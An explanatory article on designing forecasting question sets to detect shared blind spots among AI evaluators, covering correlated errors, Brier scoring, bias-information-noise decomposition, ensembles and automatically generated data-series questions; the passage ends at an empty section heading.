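# Designing forecasting question sets to reveal the blind spots that AI evaluators share

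## Why unresolved questions are used to test AI evaluators

An AI evaluator is an AI model that people rely on to assess claims, answers or other models. Researchers often consult several evaluators and treat their agreement as a sign of reliability, but the evaluators may agree because they all analysed the matter correctly or because they all missed the same thing. Forecasting questions help to distinguish these cases because nobody knows the answer when the evaluators give their probabilities, and the outcome becomes public later.

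A single outcome cannot show whether evaluators share a blind spot. Suppose that five evaluators each give an event a 90% probability, and it does not happen. They may all have overlooked something that a better forecaster would have found. But even if they read the evidence perfectly, about one in ten such events will not happen, and all five will then have favored the wrong outcome without making a mistake.

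In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) describe a real case of this kind. They asked AI models how likely it was that Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn over $56.6 million in its opening weekend. The models gave probabilities between 0.72 and 0.99, with or without access to news. The film earned $43.1 million. In the research logs that Wang and colleagues checked, models that found pessimistic forecasts treated them as remote possibilities. The models seem to have made the same mistake, but the film also earned less than every published forecast, so it is not obvious what evidence could have led a careful forecaster to expect so low a figure.

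Several evaluators have a shared blind spot when they err systematically in the same direction on an identifiable class of questions, even though information available at the time could have corrected the error. In correct convergence, evaluators agree because each has analysed the question correctly. One weak weekend at the box office can suggest a class of questions worth testing, but it cannot establish a shared blind spot.

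### Tests with known answers

Testing evaluators on questions with known answers is quicker, but it separates correct convergence from shared blind spots poorly, partly because models may have memorized the answers. A model that saw a question during training can answer it correctly without any analysis, and five models that saw it will agree. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, use the term parametric leakage for cases where the training data already contain the outcomes being tested. Checking that a question was resolved after a model's training cutoff (the date after which its training data contain little or nothing) does not fully solve the problem. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, which introduced the continually updated forecasting benchmark of that name, point out that the cutoff is usually an estimate and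 that later stages of training may add newer knowledge. They add that developers have a financial incentive to overstate their scores.

AI evaluators cannot have learned the outcome of an event during training if it has not happened yet. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes ForecastBench results, describes questions about such events as carrying no risk of training contamination, but this is true only of the outcome. Five evaluators can still all have learned the same error about the background from one mistaken article.

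The other reason is that answer keys can be wrong. A wrong key makes evaluators that solved the item correctly appear to share an error, and makes evaluators that share the key-writer's misconception appear to be right. Forecasting questions have a milder version of this problem. According to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, the forecasting platform Metaculus annuls roughly 8% of its questions because of ambiguity or other defects. Annulment makes the defect visible, whereas a wrong key can go unnoticed in a test set for years.

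The largest body of evidence that models err together nevertheless comes from questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, with 349 models answering 12,032 questions on HuggingFace and 71 models answering 14,042 on Helm, which is run at Stanford. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, and hand-labelled 450 of them for comparison.

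Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. Counting all agreement would have been misleading, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, compared with one time in three for random picking. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picking, and every pair exceeded the random figure.

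In a regression on pairs of models, having the same developer raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm; on the résumés, the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Having the same base architecture, which only the HuggingFace data recorded, added 7.6 points. With these factors held constant, accuracy also affected agreement. On Helm, the coefficients imply that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy agree on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models do, a far larger effect than that of having the same developer. Evaluators from different companies are therefore less independent than one might expect, particularly among the best models.

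When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same error. It understated the accuracy of stronger models.

There are two reasons for caution about the cause. Random picking is a generous baseline, since some wrong options are far more tempting than others, and Kim and colleagues concede that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. They also took the labelled answers as the truth. As models improve, faulty labels should make up a growing share of their remaining "errors", and on those items accurate models would agree because they are right. That would produce some of the same rise with accuracy. How much of the rise it explains, the data cannot show. (Nor do multiple-choice errors settle how strongly errors in forecasts correlate,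 which needs its own evidence.)

### From wording to outcome

A forecasting question consists of a statement about the future and a rule for deciding whether it came true. One question from Wang and colleagues is whether the first estimate of UK GDP growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the first quarter. Because the question specifies the first estimate, later revisions cannot change the answer.

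The forecast date is July 1, 2026, and the evaluator may use only what was public before then. The quarter has ended by that date, but the question is still open because the GDP figure has not been published. The resolution rule names the source that will decide the outcome, here the Office for National Statistics release on August 13. The horizon is the time between the forecast and the resolution, here 43 days. ForecastBench uses eight horizons for the same data-based question, from 7 days to ten years. Once the source publishes, the people running the test resolve the question by recording the outcome as 1 for Yes or 0 for No.

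Some forecasting questions are open-ended. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, ask, for example, who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025, with parliament's official announcement as the deciding source. The evaluator must give a name and the probability that it is right. Open questions leave more room for an unexpected answer, but they require a judgement on whether the name given matches the name announced. Chandak and colleagues use another language model to make that judgement, and they found it reliable in at least 95% of the cases they checked by hand. Using an AI evaluator to grade a test of AI evaluators is still slightly awkward, and Yes-or-No questions avoid this.

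A question can also be treated as unresolved when its outcome is known but not available to the model. Wang and colleagues scored their models after the outcomes were known, but set the forecast date later than the models' training cutoffs and screened out web pages containing information from after the forecast date. This method gives results immediately, but it depends on how well the screening works, which is not a concern for questions about events that are still open.

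### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities p and the outcomes y:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The score is strictly proper, so a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability it actually believes. The signed error, p − y, is a useful addition because a shared blind spot makes forecasts err in the same direction, and squaring the error hides whether they were too high or too low.

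Take three invented questions, the first of them the 90% miss from the opening example.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | +0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.7 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 0.04 |
| Mean | | | +0.27 | 0.313 |

The Brier score is 0.313, worse than answering 0.5 to every question. Most of the error comes from a confident miss on Question A, which accounts for 0.81 of the 0.94 total. The other two forecasts were reasonable.

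Squared probabilities are hard to read, which led Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, to propose the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Perfect forecasts score 100 on the index, and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 50. The three forecasts above score 44.0, and would have scored 74.5 without question A. The index is not the percentage of correct answers, because a forecaster that gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't is always on the right side of 50% but scores 51.

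The index is not strictly proper, although the original post claimed that it was, like the Brier score. A reader objected that on a single question it reduces to the absolute error. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, conceded the point but maintained that the ranking of models is unaffected. Absolute error rewards exaggeration, because a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected result by answering 100%. Averaging an index computed question by question would therefore favour overconfident evaluators, so the safe procedure is to average the Brier scores first and then convert the average.

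A constant forecast of 0.5 is also a weak baseline when most questions resolve the same way. A better one is the base-rate reference, a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved Yes. If that share is r, its Brier score is r × (1 − r). In the example, r is one third, so the base-rate reference scores 0.222, or 52.9 on the index. No forecaster could have known r in advance, but the reference shows how much of a score a forecaster could get without knowing anything about individual events.

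Similar scores can reflect very different gains over the base-rate reference. In Wang and colleagues' main set of 287 questions, 62% resolved Yes, which puts the reference at about 51.5, and their five best models scored 57 to 58 with search. On 110 questions from an earlier set, models without search scored 57.0 to 58.4, but the reference was 57.0.

### Candidate blind spots

Wang and colleagues looked for failures by averaging each question's Brier score over eight models. On 76 of the 287 questions the average was worse than 0.25 both with and without search, and on 28 of those no model beat a constant 0.5. Reading the models' research logs for a handful of questions suggested several kinds of error. Together with two that concern time and one that concerns optimism about events, they make six candidates that a question set can test:

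- Extrapolating a trend: models without search gave 0.60 to 0.83 to the Bank of Korea holding its interest rate in July 2026, after a long run of holds, and the bank raised it.
- Following a mistaken consensus, as with the box-office forecasts for *Moana*.
- Overestimating that events will happen: with web search alone, four models gave 0.50 to 0.75 to an uncrewed Indian space launch by mid-September that did not take place.
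- Ignoring the time allowed, so that an event gets much the same probability whether the deadline is a month or a year away.
- Relying on outdated knowledge: Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, usually treated questions about 2024 as questions about the future.
- Applying evidence to the wrong case: asked whether the US Mint would release a coin bearing Donald Trump's likeness by mid-September, models applied the slow production schedule of a gold coin to every such coin and missed a $1 coin on a faster track.

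The examples illustrate the errors but do not prove that they are systematic. Wang and colleagues chose their cases after seeing the outcomes, and it is possible to find a plausible explanation for almost any miss afterwards. The space launch error could just as easily be explained by misplaced trust in an unofficial report, since two of the four models relied on a launch window circulating on social media over newer official guidance.

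### Does a forecasting weakness carry over to other judging?

A weakness in forecasting may not carry over to other judging tasks. For example, an evaluator that ignores deadlines when it forecasts may still grade mathematical proofs well. The evidence on how much these weaknesses carry over is mixed.

Chandak and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 50,000 forecasting questions, then tested it on three benchmarks that don't involve forecasting: SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and the reasoning benchmarks MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The model's calibration, or how closely its stated confidence matched its actual success, improved on all three. This suggests that at least one component of forecasting skill transfers to other tasks. But the experiment studied the effects of training, and the benchmarks required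 the model to answer questions rather than assess someone else's answers.

Calibration may also be the skill that transfers most easily to new fields. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes models trained to judge scientific hypotheses from evidence. In an unfamiliar field, a trained model kept its probabilities on the right scale but lacked the knowledge to rank the hypotheses. This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to generalise from the candidate blind spots above, because most of them concern how evaluators read evidence.

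Studies disagree on how well general ability predicts skill at judging. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found no consistent link between general capability and skill at judging the safety of model outputs. Performance on one safety-judging task did not always predict performance on another, and the best judge in one language was not necessarily the best in another. By contrast, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that scores on a general leaderboard with no judging tasks had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on three judging benchmarks across 12 models. The correlation was 0.89 without the three Kev models, some of which the leaderboard lists in later versions than the ones tested. Broad differences in ability probably show up in many tasks at once, at least when the models differ enough, while skill at a specialised kind of judging is harder to predict.

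All of these results concern models' accuracy or calibration. None of the four studies tests whether a particular error found in models' forecasts also appears in their other judgments. If a group of evaluators repeatedly follows mistaken consensus in its forecasts, researchers could give the same evaluators essays or arguments on questions where the popular view is demonstrably wrong, and see whether they mark down the ones that dissent from it. Until someone runs such an experiment, a blind spot found by forecasting is a reason to check an evaluator's other work for the same error, but only weak evidence that the error is there.

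## When a shared wrong forecast is evidence of a shared blind spot

Evaluators' signed errors can correlate strongly over many questions simply because every evaluator faces the same outcomes. A strong correlation can therefore look like evidence of a shared blind spot even when the evaluators aren't missing the same things.

### Why errors on the same questions correlate

Let q be the best available probability of an event, the one a perfect forecaster would give from the information available at the time. Suppose that evaluator i forecasts q plus some noise, nᵢ, which averages zero and has nothing to do with the outcome or with the other evaluators' noise. In this model nobody is biased and no two evaluators share a mistake. The evaluator's signed error is then

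eᵢ = pᵢ − y = (q − y) + nᵢ

The noise differs from one evaluator to the next, but q − y is the same for all of them. For an event with q = 0.7, it is −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't. It averages zero, and its average square is q(1 − q), the irreducible uncertainty of the question. Two evaluators' errors have nothing else in common, so this is their covariance. The variance of each error is the same amount plus the variance of the noise. Hence

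correlation = E[q(1 − q)] / (E[q(1 − q)] + noise variance)

where E stands for the average over questions. If q is 0.7 throughout, the irreducible uncertainty is 0.21. Noise with a variance of 0.01 typically moves a forecast by ten percentage points. The correlation is then 0.21/0.22, or 0.95, with no shared bias at all.

Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when their forecasts are worthless. If two programs each answer every question with its own random number between 0 and 1, and half the questions resolve Yes, their signed errors have a correlation of 0.75. This is because the outcomes, which are shared by both programs, contribute a variance of 0.25 to each program's errors, while the random numbers contribute only 0.083.

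Reducing the noise raises the correlation, so better evaluators will look more alike. In line with this, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites Jeddi and colleagues' finding that the more accurate a language model's forecasts were, the more closely they followed aggregated human forecasts.

A correlation can also miss a shared bias. The calculation uses each evaluator's deviations from its own average error, so adding 0.1 to every forecast by every evaluator would leave the correlation unchanged.

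### Three models on 568 Metaculus questions

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, used a correlation of this kind to argue that AI models have become an "epistemic monoculture". Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, the titles and background texts of 568 Yes-or-No questions from Metaculus that resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models had to give a single probability for each question and could not search for news. The pairwise correlations between their signed errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro concluded that the three models "function as a single oracle with noise".

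Since two random-number generators can reach 0.75, the correlation does not support that conclusion by itself. The accuracy scores in the same study are more informative, and imply an error variance of about 0.16 per model, of which about 0.125 is common to a typical pair. The Metaculus community forecast, which combines the predictions of the platform's users, had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions. A Brier score includes both irreducible uncertainty and the forecaster's own mistakes, so the irreducible uncertainty was probably no more than 0.084. That can explain about two thirds of the models' shared error. The remaining third, about 0.04, looks like a real shared departure from the best available probability, though some of it may be due to news that Metaculus users could read and the models could not.

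Some of the outcomes were probably in the models' training data, so Spiro dropped the 154 questions on which all three models were right with more than 95% confidence, and found a correlation of 0.78 on the other 414. This filter could hardly have changed the correlation, because all three errors were close to zero on the dropped questions, and removing near-zero errors raises the covariance and the variances by about the same proportion. The filter also keeps any question whose outcome only two of the models had memorised.

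A worse problem is that the filter depends on the outcome. Suppose the models give 97% to each of 100 events they have no special knowledge of, and 97 of them happen. The filter removes the 97 successes and keeps the three misses, so well-calibrated models appear severely overconfident. GPT-4o's Brier score rose from 0.183 on the full set to 0.242 on the "clean" one. (Dropping 154 almost perfect forecasts should have raised it to about 0.25, so the two figures do not quite reconcile.) Keeping only questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff would avoid the problem, because that rule does not depend on the models' answers.

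Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, citing a study of "select crowds" by Mannes, Soll and Larrick. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, reports that the study drew on a Federal Reserve survey in which professional economists forecast economic indicators. Errors in forecasts of quantities are a poor baseline for errors in probabilities. Unbiased forecasters could not produce such low correlations on Yes-or-No questions. A forecast that lies between 0 and 1 and averages q has a variance of at most q(1 − q), so the formula above gives a correlation of at least 0.5. A fair comparison would use individual Metaculus users' errors on the same 568 questions.

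The effective number of models needs similar care. It is the number of independent forecasters whose average would reduce the error as much as the actual panel's does, and for k models with an average correlation r it is

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Three models with r = 0.77 count as 1.18 independent models. Spiro gives "approximately 1.3", which is the value for an unlimited number of such models. Both figures understate the panel's independent judgment, because the formula treats irreducible uncertainty as error that a better panel could cancel out. In the noise-only example, three evaluators with a correlation of 0.95 count as 1.03 models, although averaging them cuts the noise variance to a third.

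### Averaging signed errors over a class of questions

Spiro's average errors are better evidence of a shared blind spot than the correlations. Claude's forecasts were too high by 0.07 on average, GPT-4o's by 0.12 and Gemini's by 0.14. Irreducible uncertainty makes individual errors large, but its effect averages out over many questions, while a bias remains. On 568 independent questions, luck would rarely move the mean by more than about 0.03, so these models did give too much probability to Yes.

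The mean signed error is therefore a natural test for a shared blind spot, provided that researchers define the class of questions before they know the outcomes. Anyone who searches through twenty classes afterwards will probably find one in which the outcomes went against every evaluator by chance. Adding evaluators doesn't help, because they are all scored on the same outcomes. With 100 independent questions and q = 0.7, chance typically moves the mean by about 0.05, whether there are two evaluators or fifty.

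The questions also have to be worded consistently, so that Yes always means change or always means no change. Otherwise, an evaluator that expects too little change will put the probability of Yes too high for "Will the bank hold its interest rate?" and too low for "Will the bank raise its interest rate?", and the two errors will cancel when averaged. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *Bias, Information, Noise* by recoding a large set of geopolitical questions so that Yes always meant a change from the status quo.

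*Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) found that a model tended to underestimate how often things happen. Spiro's results show the opposite tendency, so they shouldn't be generalized to all language models. When asked for the probability of an event and then for the probability of its reverse, the model gave answers that added up to well below 1. Most of the events in that test did not happen, so the model's low answers improved its score and could be mistaken for forecasting skill. Asking reversed questions reveals the bias even when no outcomes are known.

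### Comparing evaluators with a reference forecast

A mean signed error still contains some luck, especially in a small class. Researchers can remove it by comparing the evaluators with a reference forecast, one that a strong independent source made on the same question at the same time. Market prices are a common choice. If the reference is r, the difference between the two signed errors is

(p − y) − (r − y) = p − r

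and the outcome has dropped out.

Spiro's results by category show how much difference this can make. The table compares the models' average error with the community's on 250 questions. Spiro reports the community's errors separately for questions resolved before and after November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the table averages the two periods, weighted by number of questions.

| Category | Questions | Models' mean error | Community's mean error | Difference |
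|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 24 | +0.25 | +0.14 | +0.11 |
| Society | 46 | +0.17 | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| Health | 40 | +0.12 | +0.01 | +0.11 |
| Economics | 31 | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| Geopolitics | 109 | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.03 |

The models' errors are twice as large on technology questions as on health questions, but relative to the community, the models do equally badly on both. More than half of the technology error was common to models and humans, either because unusually few of the events happened or because both groups made the same mistake, and 24 questions are too few to tell which. Health is the better candidate for a blind spot that the models share, because the community avoided the error almost entirely. Forty health questions are also a small sample, and if many of them concern the same pandemic, they form a question cluster and provide less evidence.

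Spiro draws a different conclusion from the same categories. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's launch, the models' errors by category had a correlation of 0.87 with the community's, and Spiro takes this as a sign that the models inherited human biases from their training data. They may have, but both sets of errors are calculated from the same outcomes, so this correlation has the same defect as the one between models. It is also based on only five categories, and it fell to −0.28 for later questions, although that change was not distinguishable from chance in a permutation test.

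A reference forecast has its own noise, which enters every comparison. If the reference is as noisy as the evaluators, the differences p − r will have a correlation of 0.5 between evaluators even when they share no bias. The differences also don't show which forecast was right. Researchers again need the outcomes to determine that, but they can now compare the evaluators' scores with the reference's on the same questions. Suppose the evaluators forecast 0.9, the reference forecast is 0.7, and the true probability is 0.7. The evaluators' expected Brier score is 0.25 and the reference's is 0.21. Both scores include the irreducible 0.21, so the difference between them is 0.04, the square of the evaluators' 0.2 error.

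The reference should also be independent of the evaluators, but human forecasters may consult AI models. Spiro tested for this influence on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20), but both were moving towards the eventual outcome. With that held constant, the models' estimated influence was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so this result is weak evidence that the community's forecasts were independent of the models.

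### Separating bias, information and noise

The tests so far treat any average error as bias. Satopää and colleagues divide forecasting error more finely. They explain their model with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing else should say 0.25. One who sees the first toss should say 0.5 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and this variation reflects information. One who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 0.36 without seeing a toss, which is bias. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will also say 0 or 0.5, but this variation is noise because it has no connection with the outcome.

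For real events, the model assumes a hidden quantity Z\* that sums up everything bearing on the outcome, with the event happening if Z\* is above zero. The forecaster works from an imperfect reading of it, Z. Both follow normal distributions, and Z\* has a variance of 1. The three components are

bias = E[Z] − E[Z\*]

information = Cov(Z, Z\*)

noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z\*)

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the forecaster knows everything relevant. The model also assumes forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, because otherwise they would correct for both and leave nothing to measure.

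Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts from a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015, using those made 30 days before resolution. About 19% of the possible changes happened. Untrained individuals had a bias of 0.46, information of 0.34 and noise of 0.91. Superforecasters, who were the top 2% of each year's participants and then worked together in teams, had a bias of −0.09, information of 0.60 and noise of 0.28.

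These estimates show that noise alone can produce a nonzero mean signed error. They imply that untrained individuals gave changes an average probability of about 0.38, twice the true frequency. With the bias set to zero and the noise unchanged, the average would still be 0.26. When events are rare, forecasts have more room to err upwards than downwards, so noise on the hidden scale pulls the average forecast towards 50%. Several noisy evaluators can therefore all give rare events too high a probability without sharing any mistaken idea. The derivation at the start of the section ruled this out by assuming that noise in the probabilities averages zero, an assumption that is hard to satisfy for forecasts near 0 or 1.

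The statistical model was built to compare groups of people, and it needs some adapting to find shared blind spots. It gives a whole group one figure for bias, so a single extreme evaluator could produce what looks like a common tendency. It also averages over all the questions, so opposite biases in two classes of questions would cancel. Researchers should fit it separately to each class they defined in advance, and to each evaluator. Fitting it to each evaluator is easier with AI models than with people, since an AI model can answer the same question many times. The statistical model also doesn't explain why forecasters resemble each other. Satopää and colleagues point out that correlated forecasts can come from shared information or from shared misconceptions. The method also assumes that questions are independent. It still worked in simulations when this assumption was mildly violated,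 but Satopää and colleagues warn that macroeconomic questions may depend on each other too heavily.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, applied the method to individual AI models. They trained five versions of the open model GPT-OSS-120B, each rewarded with a different scoring rule, and collected five forecasts from each version on 965 questions kept out of training. The versions trained on the Brier score and on a logarithmic score were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.1648 and 0.1653, but made different kinds of errors. Compared with the untrained model, the first had gained the most information but had hardly reduced its noise, while the second was clearly less noisy. The same contrast appeared when they retrained both versions with three random seeds. Two evaluators with nearly equal scores may therefore have quite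 different weaknesses, even when they start from the same model.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves human forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. If that also holds for AI evaluators, averaging their forecasts will do little to correct a bias they all share.

### How much disagreement helps an ensemble

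An ensemble combines several forecasts into one. For a simple average p̄ of k forecasts, an exact identity links its squared error to the errors of its members:

(p̄ − y)² = (1/k) × Σ (pᵢ − y)² − (1/k) × Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The first term on the right is the members' average squared error, and the second is their disagreement. If three members forecast 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for an event that does not happen, their average squared error is 0.537 and their disagreement is 0.047. Subtracting gives the ensemble's squared error, 0.49, which is also the square of its forecast, 0.7. The disagreement would still be 0.047 if the event had happened.

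Researchers can measure disagreement immediately because it does not depend on the outcome, and for the same reason it avoids the distortion that affects correlated errors. But low disagreement does not prove that the evaluators are right.

Researchers can test whether a dissenting model improves the result. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) did so in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, using 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters, all resolved between May and July 2025. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of GPT-OSS-120B that they had trained on other forecasting questions. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave probabilities close to Gemini's, while those from Grok 4 and the trained model differed more. The researchers had written the background research into fixed prompts in advance, so shared evidence may explain part of the similarity.

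They then used five forecasts per question, with at most three from any one model, and scored all 101 possible combinations on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. The best team had two forecasts from the trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. The best team without Grok scored about 1.7 points lower, and the best without the trained model about 0.6 lower. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the best score by less than 0.1. Grok was the hardest member to replace, although it ranked only third on its own.

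The evidence is thin for the obvious interpretation, that Grok corrected some errors the similar models shared. An average gain of 1.7 points over 113 questions adds up to about 190 points, and on this logarithmic scale an ensemble gains 100 points whenever it doubles the probability of something that then happens. Grok could therefore have produced the whole gain by raising the forecast from 10% to 20% on two questions about events that then happened. Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals and regard the ranking as more reliable than the sizes of the gaps, but the ranking could change too, because there were so few questions and the teams were chosen and tested on the same data.

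Peng and colleagues examined a larger collection of 70 forecasters from ForecastBench, in 16 groups whose members had all answered the same set of more than 1,000 questions. A forecaster here is a model with a particular prompt and particular access to information. They set aside the strongest forecaster in each group and combined the others in pairs, learning the weights from separate data. In 11 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest forecaster. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, so some may have succeeded by luck, but the result suggests that weaker forecasters' predictions often contain information that the strongest one's lack.

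Such gains are not guaranteed. The identity shows only that an ensemble is at least as accurate as its average member, and the ensemble may still be less accurate than its best member. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament in which human experts and 20 language models forecast the success of new ventures. Every ensemble the researchers tried, including one made up of the top three models, did worse than the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the weaker forecasters made the combined ranking less accurate. When adding a dissenter fails to help, the dissenter may simply be a poor forecaster, so the failure does not show that the others have no shared blind spot.

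### What to store before resolution

All of these tests depend on records that nobody can reconstruct once the outcomes are known. Researchers should keep every probability each evaluator gives, with the date and model version, rather than averages over evaluators or repeated answers, because averaging removes the evidence of noise and disagreement. They should also record each question's class, the direction of its wording and the reference forecast.

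They should also store the evaluators' reasoning. Spiro's prompt told the models not to explain their answers, so researchers cannot tell whether all three overestimated health events for the same reason. As Aitchison and colleagues note, similar probabilities can come from different lines of reasoning. An explanation written after the event is no substitute, because the outcome may have influenced it. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that scores for the quality of forecasters' explanations identified poor forecasts more reliably than excellent ones. Stored reasoning may not fully reflect how a model reached its number, but it gives researchers specific errors to look for in the next set of questions.

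Finally, the record should list the sources each evaluator consulted. Xu and colleagues recommend that tests with several AI agents report how much the agents' evidence overlaps, and cite research in which giving each agent different evidence prevented herding. If five evaluators all read the same mistaken article, their common error may disappear once they read something else. The fault more likely lies in how they interpret evidence if each read a different, accurate report and they still made the same mistake.

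## Questions generated from data series

Detecting a shared bias requires many questions of the same class, and people write questions slowly. A program can generate them much faster by taking a regularly updated dataset, such as share prices or counts of protests, and filling a template with the name of a series, a threshold and a date. When the dataset's publisher releases the figure for that date, the program can record the outcome without anyone interpreting the news.

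### How ForecastBench builds its questions

ForecastBench uses five data sources. ACLED covers political violence and protest around the world, and FRED holds economic statistics. DBnomics gathers figures from public institutions, including French weather records. Wikipedia supplies tables such as chess ratings and world records, and Yahoo Finance supplies share prices. At the benchmark's launch, Karger and colleagues had 4,375 data-series questions to choose from, 3,220 of them from ACLED and only 52 from DBnomics.

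Every night, a program adds new questions to this bank, and an AI model sorts them by topic and filters out poor ones. Every two weeks, the program draws a question set, taking the same number from each source so that ACLED does not crowd out the rest. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports 250 data-series questions per round. Each source would then supply about 50, so nearly all of the original DBnomics questions could recur in every round. Readings from neighbouring weather stations also form a question cluster.

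One DBnomics question from July 2024 was whether the average temperature at Abbeville, in northern France, would be higher on a later date than on the day forecasts were due. It went through four steps:

1. On July 12, the program generated the question and recorded the latest value in the series, 17.95°C.
2. Forecasts were due on July 21, and that day's temperature became the threshold.
3. Each evaluator gave a separate probability for each of eight later dates, the first of them July 28.
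4. After the French weather service publishes the temperatures, the program compares them. If Abbeville averaged 21.0°C on July 21 and 18.4°C on July 28, the seven-day question resolves No. (These two temperatures are invented.)

The threshold is the temperature on July 21, not the 17.95°C that the evaluators saw. To forecast well, they had to estimate how warm July 21 would be for the time of year. Suppose that late July averages 18°C at Abbeville, with a standard deviation of 3°C. If July 21 reaches 21°C, the same date a year later has only a 16% chance of being warmer. If July 21 reaches only 15°C, the chance is 84%. In both cases, a day the following January is very unlikely to be warmer. An evaluator that answers 50% for every distant date, because nobody can predict the weather that far ahead, ignores both the season and how unusual the temperature on July 21 is.

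When a model gives no forecast for a data-series question, Karger and colleagues record its forecast as 0.5. Researchers looking for shared errors should remove these entries, because otherwise two models that both failed to answer would seem to agree.

### What the threshold tests

The distance between the threshold and the current value determines which skill a question tests. If the change in a series over the horizon follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the probability that it exceeds d is

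P(change > d) = Φ((m − d) / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The mean m is the drift, the change one should expect on average. For "higher than today", d is zero. If the drift is also zero, the probability is 50% however much the series varies, so the question cannot reveal a mistaken estimate of variability. With a distant threshold, the estimate of s matters a great deal.

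For a share price with no drift and a standard deviation of 5% over the next month, the table compares the correct probabilities with those of two mistaken evaluators.

| Evaluator's assumption | Higher than today | Up more than 10% | Down more than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Last month's 5% rise will continue | 84% | 16% | 0.1% |
| Standard deviation is 7.5% | 50% | 9% | 9% |

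Asking about both a rise and a fall of the same size shows which mistake an evaluator is making. One that extrapolates an upward trend will overestimate the probability of the rise and underestimate that of the fall, whereas one that overestimates variability will overestimate both. These errors are harder to tell apart in a question set that only includes rises, because both make the evaluator's probabilities too high.

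Misjudging variability barely raises the expected Brier score. Extrapolating the trend adds 0.12 on the "higher than today" question, but overestimating the standard deviation by half adds only 0.005 on the 10% question and would add no more than about 0.01 at any other threshold. Researchers should therefore group questions by how far away the threshold is and compare the average forecast in each group with how often the events happened.

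A fixed percentage is a poor way to set that distance. Karger and colleagues asked whether the chess player Sarasadat Khademalsharieh's rating would be at least 1% higher than on July 21, 2024. Her last recorded rating was 2489, so she needed to gain about 25 points, which is a lot for an established player, whereas a share price can rise by 1% in a day. Thresholds are easier to compare when researchers set them in multiples of each series' standard deviation.

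Quantile questions test estimates of variability more directly. Bastani and colleagues give the example of estimating the 95th percentile of the seven-day change in Apple's share price. If an evaluator's estimates are right, the actual changes should stay below them about 95% of the time. If the changes stay below each of five evaluators' estimates only 80% of the time over many separate weeks, all five underestimate how often large rises occur.

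### Misread definitions

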